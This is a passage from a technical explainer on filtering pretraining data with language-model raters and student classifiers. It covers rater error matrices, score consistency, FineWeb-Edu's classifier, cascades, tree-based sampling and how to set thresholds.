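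With 100 texts, chance can shift an RMSE by roughly 0.07, so the winner's lead over the runner-up, which had an RMSE of 0.97, could easily be due to chance. The lowest of 24 RMSEs is also likely to understate that rater's true error, because selecting the lowest favors raters that happened to do well on these texts. The set is large enough to rule out a rater with an RMSE of 1.4, but the developer needs new labels that weren't used in the selection to measure how accurate the chosen rater is.

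### Writing the errors as a matrix

Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, tried to measure a rater's errors without human labels. Their method, DS2, is for instruction examples, which are pairs of a request and a good response used to train a model after pretraining. They pooled 300,000 of these from five public collections and had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B each score all of them.

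The raters scored examples from 1 to 10, and the team then merged the lowest four scores and the highest two to get a scale of 0 to 5. They report that asking for 0 to 5 directly tends to produce a 3 for most examples. Although the prompt told the raters to spread their scores out, scores from Llama and Mistral still clustered at 3, while GPT-4o mini used the middle of the scale more evenly. The three models rated the same examples, so these distributions can't all be right. Some individual scores were also plainly wrong. A GPT-4 model gave a 5 to an answer stating that Donald Trump had not been shot in 2024, probably because the model's training data ended before the shooting.

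A *score transition matrix* sets out how often a rater turns each true score into each possible rating. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$T_{ij}=P(\text{rated } j\mid \text{truly } i)$$

A perfect rater's matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The shares that Ali and colleagues published for Gemma and Mistral form matrices of this kind, with human labels as the true scores. The matrix below is an invented example for a rater with three scores.

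| | Rated low | Rated medium | Rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly low | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Truly medium | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Truly high | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

This looks like a decent rater. It recognises 70% of the high documents and mistakes only one low document in twenty for a high one. But a developer who keeps the documents rated high needs the reverse probability, which is the filter's precision. Bayes' rule gives it:

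$$P(\text{truly high}\mid\text{rated high})=\frac{P(\text{rated high}\mid\text{truly high})\,P(\text{truly high})}{P(\text{rated high})}$$

Suppose that of 10,000 documents, 7,000 are truly low, 2,000 medium and 1,000 high. The rater marks 5% of the low documents (350), 20% of the medium (400) and 70% of the high (700) as high, for a total of 1,450. Only 700 of those, or 48%, are truly high. If the corpus had 8,000 low documents, 1,800 medium and 200 high, the same rater would mark 900 as high, and only 140 of them, or 16%, would be truly high.

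### Estimating the matrix without true labels

Bayes' rule requires the matrix and the true share of each score, and neither is known for 300,000 unlabelled examples. Pang and colleagues estimate both from the raters' scores, without labels. They use a small model to turn each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Then they find each example's two nearest neighbours and assume that all three have the same true score, so any disagreement between the three ratings must be the rater's error.

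The case of two scores, low and high, is simple enough to follow by hand. Let $p$ be the share of examples that are truly high, $a$ the chance that the rater marks a truly high example as high, and $b$ the chance that it marks a truly low one as high. If the rater's errors on neighbouring examples are independent, the chances that it rates one example high, both of a pair, and all three of a group are

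$$m_1=pa+(1-p)b,\qquad m_2=pa^2+(1-p)b^2,\qquad m_3=pa^3+(1-p)b^3$$

The developer can count how often each of these happens, which gives three equations with three unknowns. Suppose the frequencies are 38%, 22% and 15.92%. The solution is $p=0.3$, $a=0.8$ and $b=0.2$, so 30% of the examples are truly high and the rater is right 80% of the time. A mirror-image solution, in which the rater is wrong 80% of the time, also fits, and the developer has to rule it out by assuming the rater is better than chance. With six scores there are far more combinations to count, and a computer finds the matrix that fits them best.

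By this estimate, GPT-4o mini's errors were mostly between adjacent scores. Llama and Mistral made more errors and bigger ones.

The method's weak point is its assumption that texts with similar embeddings deserve the same rating. Embeddings mainly capture what a text is about, and two texts on the same subject can differ a lot in quality. On the web, a clear explanation of photosynthesis and a page selling grow lamps could easily be neighbours. In one of the groups that Pang and colleagues print, all three examples are about the colour of Mars. GPT-4o mini gave a two-word answer a 2, a full sentence with a reason a 5, and a multiple-choice question a 1. All three ratings may well be correct, but the method has to count at least two of them as errors. Pang and colleagues argue that the estimate can tolerate some bad groups because it averages over all of them. They cite earlier work on images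 in which a similar method still outperformed its rivals when a fifth of the examples violated the assumption.

As a check, the paper also reports the average gap between each example's score and its neighbours' scores. Before any correction, this gap was at most one point for 81% of examples with GPT-4o mini and 58% with Llama. After correction, the Llama figure rose to 79%, but this increase is weak support because the correction moves scores towards those of their neighbours, which would narrow the gap whether or not the neighbours were truly alike.

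Errors that neighbours share are a worse problem, because the method can't detect them. For example, raters tend to score thin pages in an encyclopaedic style too highly, and these pages are likely to be close together. In the extreme case, the rater always gives all three neighbours the same score, right or wrong. All three counts are then 38%, and the equations return $a=1$ and $b=0$, which would mean the rater never makes a mistake. Pang and colleagues also assume that one matrix fits every example, which they acknowledge may be too strong. A rater that is reliable on recipes and poor on legal judgments needs two matrices, and a single estimate will mix the two.

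### How steady the scores are

Some of a rater's error is random, so a second run can give a different score. How often this happens depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests in which models repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same answers three times at temperature 0, and 94% of the scores were identical in all three runs. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.60 with those of a second model, so one rater's consistency is weak evidence that another rater would agree with it.

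A model's consistency also depends on the task. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested three models on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, and the most consistent, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. When two of the models judged summaries, they were consistent about coherence but very inconsistent about fluency. When models compare pairs, temperature seems to affect consistency much less than difficulty does. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured a small Qwen model's inconsistency at about 0.13 on an easy test set and 0.38 on a hard one, and neither figure changed much between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.9. For a filter, the hard cases are the documents near the threshold, where a change of one point decides whether a document stays.

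Averages over many items are far steadier than single scores. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini scored 200 items per task ten times each, and the 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. A repeated run can therefore give nearly the same average even if different documents pass the filter.

Rewording the prompt, including translating it, can also shift the scores. When Negoiță and colleagues switched from an English prompt to a Romanian one, the error grew for ten of their twelve models, rising from 1.00 to 1.48 for Llama 3.3 70B. The other two models, including the one they chose, did slightly better in Romanian, so it makes sense to test the exact prompt and model together.

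It is harder to tell whether raters favour long documents. About 60% to 70% of the examples that Pang and colleagues selected came from WizardLM, which made up a third of their pool. Its answers are on average 13 times as long as those in Flan v2, a collection of the same size. The raters may favour length, or WizardLM may be better, and the team classes its quality as high. A developer with human labels can tell which is true by grouping the labelled documents by length and comparing the rater's average error in each group. If the rater scores long pages a point higher than people do, but not short pages, it is favouring length.

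A new version of a model can change the scores even if the prompt stays the same. On the Romanian texts with the English prompt, the error of the 70-billion-parameter Llama fell from 1.42 in version 3 to 1.25 in 3.1 and 1.00 in 3.3, so its scores must have changed. Gemma 3 27B ranked the pages of Ali and colleagues better than Gemma 2 27B did, but its F1 score was roughly half as high. Anyone who upgraded halfway through a job and kept the old threshold would have filtered the two halves differently. Recording the exact version and scoring the human-labelled set again whenever the version changes guards against this. These precautions matter most with commercial services, because the provider decides when to withdraw a version.

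### What the remedies achieve and cost

The obvious remedy for unsteady scores is to ask several times and average. Suppose a rater's scores are off by a constant $b$ on average, and each run adds independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of $k$ runs then has a root mean square error of

$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{k}}$$

With $b=0.8$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the error is 0.94 with one run and 0.83 with the average of five, and it stays above 0.8 however many runs are averaged. Extra runs help little because most of the error is not random. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, came to the same conclusion. A single run was reliable enough for nine of the twelve models and two runs were enough for the rest, but each model erred in its own direction, so "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Where a service exposes token probabilities,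 averaging the possible scores weighted by their probabilities has the same effect as averaging repeated runs, and it takes only one call.

Using several raters helps to the extent that their errors differ. The shares published by Ali and colleagues allow a rough test. People gave the 511 English pages an average score of 1.3, while Mistral gave them about 1.8, Llama 3.3 70B about 2.1 and Gemma about 2.7. The three models average 2.2, which is nearly a point too high and further from the human average than Mistral alone. All three scored the pages too high, and averaging can't cancel an error they share. It may still improve the ranking if the models misjudge different pages.

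Ali and colleagues trained a separate student classifier for each of their three raters and kept a document only if all three students ranked it high enough. This stricter rule guards against biases peculiar to one rater, but it lowers recall, since a low ranking from one student is enough to discard a good page. It was also expensive to set up, because the three raters each scored more than 14 million documents three times, for a total of over 126 million ratings.

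Accepting a document when *any* rater scores it highly discards fewer documents, but it also lets in the documents that each rater overestimates. It doesn't seem to work better than using a single rater. Pang and colleagues pooled the examples that had received a 5 from any of three raters, about 8,000 in all, and added 2,000 that all three had given a 4. A model trained on these averaged 58.2 on five benchmarks, compared with between 58.1 and 58.7 when the examples were selected by one rater's scores.

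They correct the scores by first using Bayes' rule to estimate how many examples at each score are wrong. They then pick out that many examples whose scores agree least with their neighbours' scores, and these become candidates for a new score based on those neighbours. Because high scores are rare and 3s are common, this method tends to lower high scores towards 3, so they use a confidence measure to limit the changes. Even with that limit, the number of high scores fell and the number of 3s rose.

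Correcting the scores adds only 25 minutes on ordinary processors to about six hours of rating on a cluster with eight GPUs. The benefit is less certain. For models trained on 10,000 selected examples, correction raised the benchmark average from 60.2 to 61.4 with GPT-4o mini's scores, from 59.2 to 60.2 with Llama's and from 60.7 to 61.1 with Mistral's. Nearly all of the gain with GPT-4o mini's scores came from a mathematics test on which the model went from 62% to 67.5%, a difference of 11 questions, because Pang and colleagues used only 200 questions from that test. The average did rise for all three raters, but with a different base model, correcting Mistral's scores made no difference to the average.

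If human labels exist, the developer can use a simpler correction that needs no assumption about neighbours. Each of the rater's scores is replaced with the average human score of the documents that received it. In the English sample from Ali and colleagues, pages that Gemma scored 3 had an average human score of about 1.7, and those it scored 4 averaged about 2.4. The correction removes most of Gemma's tendency to score too high and requires no further model calls. It can't repair the ranking, because two pages that both got a 4 still get the same number. The averages also depend on the mix of documents, so the developer would have to weight the labelled pages to match the crawl before trusting the figures.

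## Training a small classifier to score the whole corpus

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) describes an early case of extending a large model's judgments to a whole corpus. To train phi-1, a small model for writing Python, the team started with more than 35 million Python files and samples from The Stack, a public collection of source code, and from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. They had GPT-4 judge how useful about 100,000 of them would be to a beginner. They then turned each labelled file into an embedding, using an existing code model, and trained a random forest to predict GPT-4's judgment from the embedding. A random forest combines the predictions of a set of decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no tests on the numbers in the embedding.

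The forest then scored all the files, and the team kept about 6 billion of the 35 billion tokens. A model of 350 million parameters trained on that subset solved 17.7% of a set of short programming problems. The same model trained for longer on the unfiltered files solved 12.2%.

### What it would cost to rate everything

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. If Llama 3 70B read all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, the corpus that Penedo and colleagues filtered to make FineWeb-Edu, that would take

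$$2\times(70\times10^{9})\times(15\times10^{12})=2.1\times10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

If an H100, a common Nvidia data-centre GPU, sustains 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its rated maximum, the job takes 1.5 million GPU hours. On 9 November 2026, the GPU rental company Spheron charged $2.20 an hour for an H100 on spot terms, which are cheaper because the company can take the machine back at short notice. At that price, reading the corpus once costs $3.2 million. The estimate leaves out processing the rubric with each page and writing the justification.

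By the usual estimate for training, the same computation would be enough to train a 270-billion-parameter model on the 1.3 trillion tokens that FineWeb-Edu kept. Few developers would use that much computation to choose data. A 12-billion-parameter rater, like the one Negoiță and colleagues used, would reduce the cost to about $550,000.

Rating a sample takes much less compute by comparison. Llama 3 70B needs about 70 GPU hours to read 460,000 pages at 1,500 tokens each, including the rubric, and some more time to write the short justifications. Scoring all of FineWeb with the student classifier took 6,000 H100 hours, or about $13,000 at the same hourly price.

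### FineWeb-Edu's classifier, step by step

To choose a rater, the team tried two of Mistral's Mixtral models, Llama 3 70B, and a jury that combined the scores of all three. Llama 3 alone gave the most reliable results, according to *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's web account of the project. Penedo and colleagues report that Llama 3 labelled 460,000 pages, with 410,000 used to train the small classifier and 50,000 held back to test it. The web account gives a total of 500,000, with 450,000 for training and 45,000 for testing.

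To turn pages into numbers, the team used Snowflake-arctic-embed, an existing embedding model. They froze it, meaning that training left its parameters unchanged, and fitted a linear regression to its output. If $e(x)$ is the embedding of page $x$, the predicted score is

$$\hat s(x)=w\cdot e(x)+b$$

and training looks for the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise the squared differences between $\hat s(x)$ and Llama's scores. Freezing makes the training quick, and a developer who stores the embeddings can later fit a second regression for a different rubric at almost no cost. The drawback is that the regression can only use what the embedding already contains. If two pages differ in a way that the embedding model ignores, they get the same score.

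The team trained the student for 20 passes over the training pages, saving versions along the way, and kept the one with the highest F1 score on the held-out pages. The published F1 is slightly inflated because the team used the same pages to choose the version and to test it. They then rounded each prediction to a whole number from 0 to 5 and treated 3 or more as educational, so a page with a raw prediction of 2.5 passes.

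With that cut-off, the student's F1 score was 82%, measured against Llama's labels. The classifier's model card, the page of documentation published with it, gives a full table of the student's scores against Llama's for 46,867 held-out pages. Grouping the scores into keep and discard gives this:

| | Student scores 3 or more | Student scores below 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama scored 3 or more | 2,679 | 1,660 |
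| Llama scored below 3 | 834 | 41,694 |

Measured against Llama's labels, the student has 76% precision and 62% recall on educational pages. Its F1 score is 68% for those pages and 97% for the others. The two scores average close to 82%, so the published figure appears to be their average. Anyone who reads it as the F1 for educational pages alone will think the student is much better at finding them than it is.

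The student agrees with Llama on 94.7% of the decisions in this table, only 4 percentage points more than the 90.7% that a program would get by discarding every page.

Most of the errors are near misses. The student gives a 2 to 1,589 of the 1,660 pages it wrongly discards, and Llama gave a 2 to 764 of the 834 pages the student wrongly keeps. Llama's scores are least reliable for such pages, so the student may be right about some of them.

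The student also gives fewer high scores than its rater. Llama gave 125 pages a 5, while the student gave only three pages a 5. This is normal for a regression that minimises squared error, because when the embedding leaves the score uncertain, the best prediction is the average of the likely scores. If Llama gives pages with a certain embedding a 2 two thirds of the time and a 4 the rest of the time, the best prediction for all of them is 2.67. The student's predictions are therefore closer to the middle of the scale, and it gives a 4 much less often than the rater does. A threshold copied from one to the other will pass a different number of pages.

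### Faster students and more capable ones

FastText, the classifier used in *MiniCPM4*, needs far less computation per document. It learns a vector for each word and, usually, for short runs of words. To score a document, it averages the document's vectors and applies a linear formula to the average. It runs quickly on ordinary processors and has no limit on document length.

Spheron estimates that eight H100s can identify the language of 8 terabytes of text an hour with fastText, but can score only 1.2 terabytes an hour for quality with a small version of BERT, a type of neural network that reads words in context. On ordinary processors, it estimates 500 gigabytes an hour for fastText and 80 for BERT, a similar ratio. The speeds look optimistic, because at 1.2 terabytes an hour, scoring FineWeb's 44 terabytes would have taken about 300 GPU hours, a twentieth of what Hugging Face needed with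 its embedding model. The ratio is more believable, and it explains why a team with few GPUs would choose fastText.

Averaging saves computation but discards nearly all information about word order, so fastText mostly learns which words and phrases good documents tend to contain. It will give similar scores to a page that explains photosynthesis correctly and one that gets the steps backwards, because they use the same vocabulary.

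*MiniCPM4* tried to compensate by giving fastText better examples. It added candidate data to the last steps of a model's training and measured how much the model improved. Data that helped could then supply positive examples for the classifier. FastText then imitates a judgment based partly on how useful the data is for training, though it can still use only vocabulary to do so.

Other teams have trained larger students. For *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), Essential AI trained a language model with half a billion parameters to label every document in a 24-trillion-token corpus in twelve categories, such as topic, format and complexity. The model's agreement with other annotators was within 3% of that of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is 64 times its size. A student like this can learn more than a linear regression can and label many properties at once.

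A generative model is also much slower than a network that takes ready-made embeddings as input. Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) at Amazon compared the two when they extended the same set of categories to cover how quickly a page dates and how specific it is to one culture. They had Qwen 2.5 32B label 14 million documents, about thirty times as many as for FineWeb-Edu, and trained a half-billion-parameter generative model on the labels. They then trained a 73-million-parameter network to predict several properties together from embeddings, and it ran 50 times as fast as the generative model.

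A developer can also fine-tune the whole embedding model on the rater's labels. This takes more computation during training but little or no more during scoring, and it lets the student learn distinctions that the original embedding did not capture. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach for a Japanese model, using a BERT-based embedding model fine-tuned on labels from Qwen3-32B.

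A student's scores can be used to set how often documents are sampled, rather than to decide which ones to keep. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes the data for Marin, an open project that began with 18.7 billion documents from 152 existing datasets. A trained scorer puts each document in one of five quality bands, and a second model assigns it to one of 40 topics, which makes 200 groups. The team then ran more than 1,000 small training experiments to decide how often to sample from each group. A roughly accurate student can be good enough for this, because a document in the wrong band may still end up in the training data, only more or less often than it should.

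### Sending the rater only where it is needed

Rating a random sample wastes many calls to the rater. If nearly every page in a large group of product listings is useless, a hundred ratings are enough to show it, and a thousand more add little. To avoid this, *TBDFiltering*, a method from Google, arranges the corpus in a tree. The root is the whole corpus, which splits into clusters of pages with similar embeddings, and these split into smaller clusters.

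The method starts at the trunk, where it draws a fixed number $N$ of pages at random from the cluster and has the rater judge each one good or bad. If the share of good pages is at least $1-\beta$, it keeps the whole cluster, and if the share is at most $\alpha$, it discards the whole cluster. If the share falls between these thresholds, the cluster is too mixed to decide on as a whole, so the method moves on to the smaller clusters inside it.

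As an invented example, suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.2 and 30% of the pages sampled from the whole corpus are good. The method then splits the corpus into three clusters. It keeps all the school lessons, because 92% of the sampled pages are good, and discards all the product listings, where only 3% are. Forum posts are 40% good, so it splits them again into repair threads (85% good, kept) and small talk (10% good, discarded). The rater has judged six samples, including the first, and every page in the corpus has been either kept or discarded.

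The researchers prove a guarantee for this procedure. If it ends with $K$ clusters, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the share of good pages among those it keeps is at least

$$1-\beta-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1.3K/\delta)}{N}}$$

and the method calls the rater at most $2KN$ times. With 1,000 clusters, 1,000 ratings per cluster and $\delta=0.05$, the square root is about 0.10. If $\beta$ is 0.2, at least 70% of the kept pages are good, and the method needs at most 2 million ratings. The size of the corpus appears nowhere in the formula, so the limit is the same for a billion pages as for 40 billion, provided that they fall into the same number of clusters.

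That condition is the method's weak point, because embeddings group pages mainly by subject. If good and bad pages on a subject are thoroughly mixed, the method has to keep splitting until the clusters are tiny and it no longer saves any work. When it stops early, it treats every page in a cluster alike, so it discards an excellent buying guide along with the product listings around it. The guarantee also doesn't protect against a biased rater, because "good" means good in the rater's judgment.

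The Google team trained Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens from FineWeb, the Pile and C4. Across eight benchmarks, models trained on the selected pages did better than models trained on random ones. They also did better than models trained on pages selected with FineWeb-Edu's method. The two filters used the same prompt but different raters, so, as the team acknowledges, the better result could be due to the rater instead of the tree.

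### A model that extracts the text as well

All of these methods start from text that a program has extracted from a web page, and the program may delete a table or leave a menu in the middle of a paragraph. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) replaces both extraction and filtering with one language model. A developer writes a specification of useful training text in ordinary language. The model receives a page's raw HTML, the code a browser uses to display it, and either turns it into clean text or discards the page.

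From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, this produced 13.5 times as many tokens as the method behind DCLM, a 2024 corpus with a strict fastText filter, and 1.3 times as many as the method behind Nemotron-CC. Models of 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters trained on the result also predicted test text better, with up to 12.9% fewer bits per byte, a measure that, like perplexity, falls as prediction improves. It is unusual for a filter to improve both quantity and quality, but some of the gain may come from the cleaner extraction, and the headline figures don't separate its effect from the filter's.

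Reading raw HTML with a large model costs even more than reading extracted text, since most of a page's code is clutter. *Pulpie* (Minhas and Nigam, 2026) reports that 70% of the blocks on a typical page contain boilerplate, such as navigation and advertisements. The paper's extractor, with 210 million parameters, costs $7,900 per billion pages to run, and a rival with 600 million costs $159,000. Both are much smaller than a normal rater, yet running them on a pool of 39.1 billion pages, like that of Li and colleagues, would cost about $300,000 and $6 million respectively.

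Liang therefore trained a cascade to imitate the large model. A cascade is a series of classifiers ordered from least to most compute, in which the earlier ones handle the easy pages so that the later ones have fewer to process. This one consists of fastText, a network of 26 million parameters, and a BERT model of 68 million. The project used it to build Atlantic-CC, a corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens.

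A cascade saves compute because each stage discards some pages and passes on the rest, so later stages score fewer pages. Suppose three stages use 1, 20 and 60 units of compute per page, the first passes on 40% of pages and the second passes on half of those. The average is $1+0.4\times20+0.2\times60=21$ units per page, about a third of the compute needed to run the last stage on everything. But a good page has to pass all three stages. If each one keeps 97% of the good pages that reach it, the cascade keeps 91%. Developers therefore usually set the early stages to discard only pages that are almost certainly bad.

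littlelearner-ll's *LittleCurriculum Filter* is a small public example of this design. It selects pages suited to children up to the fifth grade. Its fastText stage is a 57-megabyte file, and its second classifier, a newer relative of BERT, is 299 megabytes. Both were trained on a large model's labels for FineWeb-Edu pages, and a single command runs the whole filter.

Liang's cascade agrees with the large model on 94.6% of filtering decisions. FineWeb-Edu's student agreed with Llama almost exactly as often, but its recall was 62%. Whether the cascade is better depends on how many pages the large model keeps. If the large model kept 9% of them, as Llama did, 94.6% agreement would be only a few points higher than the cascade would get by discarding everything. If it kept half, and the cascade's errors were split evenly between wrongly kept and wrongly discarded pages, precision and recall would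 both be 94.6%. The large model's yield suggests that it discards much less than the strict filters do, so the cascade probably reproduces its large model's decisions better than FineWeb-Edu's student does.

The cascade's data also trained better models than the large model's own data had. The best bits per byte fell by a further 5.3% to 9.1% for the two larger model sizes. One would normally expect a copy that disagrees with the original on one page in nineteen to do slightly worse. The cascade's data may have been better because the cascade took little enough compute to run on many more pages, which gave the models more varied text, or because it smoothed out some of the large model's random errors.

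### Long pages and rare ones

Even a well-trained student can mis-score a long document if it reads only the beginning. The embedding model in FineWeb-Edu's classifier reads at most 512 tokens, or about 380 words of English, and a topic classifier that NVIDIA distributes for data curation has the same limit. Text after that point has no effect on the score. A long lecture that opens with a page of acknowledgements is scored only on the acknowledgements, and a document with a tidy introduction can enter the corpus even if the next 5,000 words are machine-generated filler.

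*TBDFiltering* reports that more than 95% of its documents had fewer than 2,048 tokens, and concludes that long documents hardly mattered to its method. That is fair by document count, but models train on tokens. If 95 pages average 500 tokens and five average 6,000, those five hold 39% of the text, and a student limited to 512 tokens reads less than a tenth of each.

The limit also adds noise to the training. If the rater reads the whole page and marks it down for something in the last paragraph, the student has to learn a low score from an opening that looks fine. A developer can avoid this by showing both models the same extract. To score long pages properly, the developer can split them into pieces and average the scores, as the Google team did, or choose a student with a longer window. Both options take more computation.

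Rare kinds of document are harder to deal with. Li and colleagues labelled 500,000 documents from their pool of 39.1 billion. If a certain kind of document makes up one in a million of the pool, there are about 39,000 of them, but the expected number in the sample is 0.5. The chance that the sample contains none at all is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{500{,}000}\approx e^{-0.5}\approx 61\%$$

The student will still score each of the 39,000 pages, based on whatever it resembles. Chess games written in notation look like garbled text, for example, and a student that has learned to mark down garbled text will probably discard them all. Overall agreement between student and rater won't reveal this, because the test pages come from the same random sample as the training pages and are just as unlikely to include a chess game.

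Enlarging the random sample is a slow way to find more examples of a rare type. The rater would have to label 100 million random documents to expect 100 examples of a type that occurs once in a million. It takes far less work to search for the type with keywords or a list of websites and have the rater label a few hundred of the results. Those pages should make up a sensible share of the training set, and some should go into the test set, with agreement reported separately for them. This only works for types that someone has thought of in advance.

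### How the two sets of errors combine

A student learns to predict the rater's scores, including the wrong ones. Random errors do the least harm, because the student averages them out and can end up more accurate than the rater. If the rater gives similar pages a 2 half the time and a 4 half the time, a student trained on thousands of them will predict a 3, which may well be closer to a careful reader's score than either rating.

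A student can't average out an error that the rater makes consistently. FineWeb-Edu's student was trained on scores from Llama 3 70B, which gave high scores far more often than Ali and colleagues' annotators did, and overestimates that the student reproduces count as correct in its F1 score. The student tends to predict scores closer to the middle, which probably cancels part of the inflation, though unintentionally.

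Suppose that a rater matches careful readers on 85% of decisions to keep or discard, an invented figure, and that the student matches the rater on 94.6%. If the student is equally likely to depart from the rater whether the rater is right or wrong, it agrees with readers in two situations: the rater is right and the student follows it, or the rater is wrong and the student departs from it. With only two possible decisions, departing from a wrong one gives the right one. The total is

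$$0.85\times0.946+0.15\times0.054=0.804+0.008=0.812$$

or about 81%.

Recall can fall by much more than four points. For example, a rater might accept 80% of the pages that readers would keep. A student like FineWeb-Edu's keeps 62% of the pages its rater accepts and 2% of those its rater rejects. Under the same assumption of independence, the student would keep $0.80\times0.62+0.20\times0.02$, or 50%, of the pages that readers would keep.

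However, errors are seldom independent. The student's agreement with readers depends on how many of its disagreements with the rater fall on documents the rater got wrong. With the same 85% and 94.6%, that agreement can be anywhere between the first and last rows of this table.

| Share of the student's departures that correct a mistake by the rater | Agreement with readers |
|---|---|
| None | 79.6% |
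| 15% (independent errors) | 81.2% |
| Half | 85.0% |
| All | 90.4% |

Both models tend to have trouble with borderline pages. If the rater's mistakes there are close to random, many of the student's disagreements with the rater will be corrections, and the student can end up at least as accurate as the rater. If the rater's mistakes follow a pattern, such as giving high scores to thin pages in an encyclopaedic style, the student learns and repeats the pattern. It then disagrees with the rater mostly on pages the rater scored correctly, and agreement falls towards the value in the first row.

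That first row is less than two points below the independent case, so patterned errors barely lower the overall figure. They do more damage by concentrating in particular types of page. At 80% agreement, scattered errors leave some noise in every subject, while concentrated errors could mean that the filter keeps nearly every thin encyclopaedic page on the web or discards nearly every repair thread. A developer can't tell which has happened from the rater's accuracy and the student's agreement with the rater. To measure the combined error directly, the developer can have people label a few hundred of the pages that the student scored, then break the errors down by type of page.

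## Setting the threshold for keeping a document

Once the student classifier has scored the corpus, the developer has to use billions of scores to choose the training documents. Most published corpora keep documents that score above a fixed threshold or fall in a top percentage. Other teams require a document to meet several minimum scores, or keep nearly all documents and vary how often the model trains on each one. Two rules that select almost the same documents at first can select very different ones after the rater, the crawl or the length of the training run changes.

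### A fixed score

For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues kept pages that scored at least 3 out of 5. They had filtered FineWeb at several thresholds and trained a 1.71-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens from each version. A threshold of 3 gave the best average score. It was a compromise between tests of knowledge and reasoning, which gain from educational text, and tests such as HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. In longer runs of 350 billion tokens, filtering at 3 raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

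A looser version of the corpus uses a threshold of 2 instead of 3. *GneissWeb* (2025) gives its size as 5.4 trillion tokens, compared with 1.3 trillion for the stricter version. FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens, so lowering the threshold by one point raises the share kept from 9% to 36%.

In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each version. They used a trillion tokens per model, 73% from the version being tested and the rest from a mix of other data that was the same for every model.

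| Test | Cut at 3 | Cut at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.9 | 42.4 |
| ARC, harder questions | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| HellaSwag | 70.7 | 75.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 76.4 | 79.5 |
| Average of ten tests | 53.2 | 53.2 |

The averages are identical, but the models have different strengths. A developer who wants both sets of strengths might do better to mix two corpora than to tune the threshold on one. *SmolLM2* (2025) combined 60% FineWeb-Edu with 40% DCLM, the stronger of the two on HellaSwag. The mixture matched DCLM on HellaSwag and nearly matched FineWeb-Edu on the knowledge tests.

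FineWeb-Edu keeps documents whose scores round to 3 or more, so its real threshold is a raw score of 2.5. The lowest raw score in the data shown on Hugging Face's *fineweb edu* page is 2.52. By the same rounding, the looser version should start at 1.5. Anyone who runs the public classifier and keeps only documents with raw scores of 3.0 or more will get a smaller and stricter corpus than the published one.

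A developer who sets a fixed threshold has to check the score distribution to know how much text will pass. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) scored individual lines of web pages from 0 to 1. A threshold of 0.50 removed 8% of the data, and a threshold of 0.90 removed only 25%. Small models trained on the two versions reached about the same HellaSwag score, which gave no reason to prefer either threshold. By contrast, if a rater's scores cluster at 3, raising the threshold from 3 to 4 discards most of the text that passed at 3.

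### A top percentage

The DCLM team ranked documents with a fastText classifier and kept the top 10%. *FineWeb HQ Classifiers* describes the same rule for FineWeb and its multilingual successor. With a percentage cutoff, the developer knows in advance roughly how large the corpus will be, and the same documents are kept even if the rater scores everything a point too high.

A percentage threshold is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. DCLM's 10% is a share of the documents that had already passed a set of hand-written rules. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that, in a sample of raw crawl text, rules of this kind left 13% of the tokens and the full DCLM procedure left 2.1%, which is 16% of the tokens that had passed the rules. This share is higher than 10% even though the procedure also removes duplicates, so the selected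 documents are probably longer than average. A developer who needs a certain number of tokens should therefore set the threshold as a percentage of tokens rather than documents.

### The same thresholds after a change of rater

Suppose a corpus has 10 million documents averaging 1,000 tokens each, and one million of them meet the criteria. The table below uses invented numbers to show how two raters score the corpus. Rater B ranks documents slightly better than rater A but tends to give higher scores.

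| Score | Rater A: documents | of which good | Rater B: documents | of which good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000,000 | 0 | 2,000,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 3,500,000 | 60,000 | 2,400,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2,300,000 | 230,000 | 2,500,000 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 900,000 | 450,000 | 1,900,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 270,000 | 230,000 | 1,050,000 | 600,000 |
| 5 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 | 140,000 |

To get the results for a threshold, add up the rows from that score upwards.

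| Rater and threshold | Tokens kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 3 or more | 1.2 billion | 59% | 71% |
| A, 2 or more | 3.5 billion | 27% | 94% |
| B, 3 or more | 3.1 billion | 30% | 94% |
| B, 2 or more | 5.6 billion | 18% | 99% |
| B, 4 or more | 1.2 billion | 62% | 74% |

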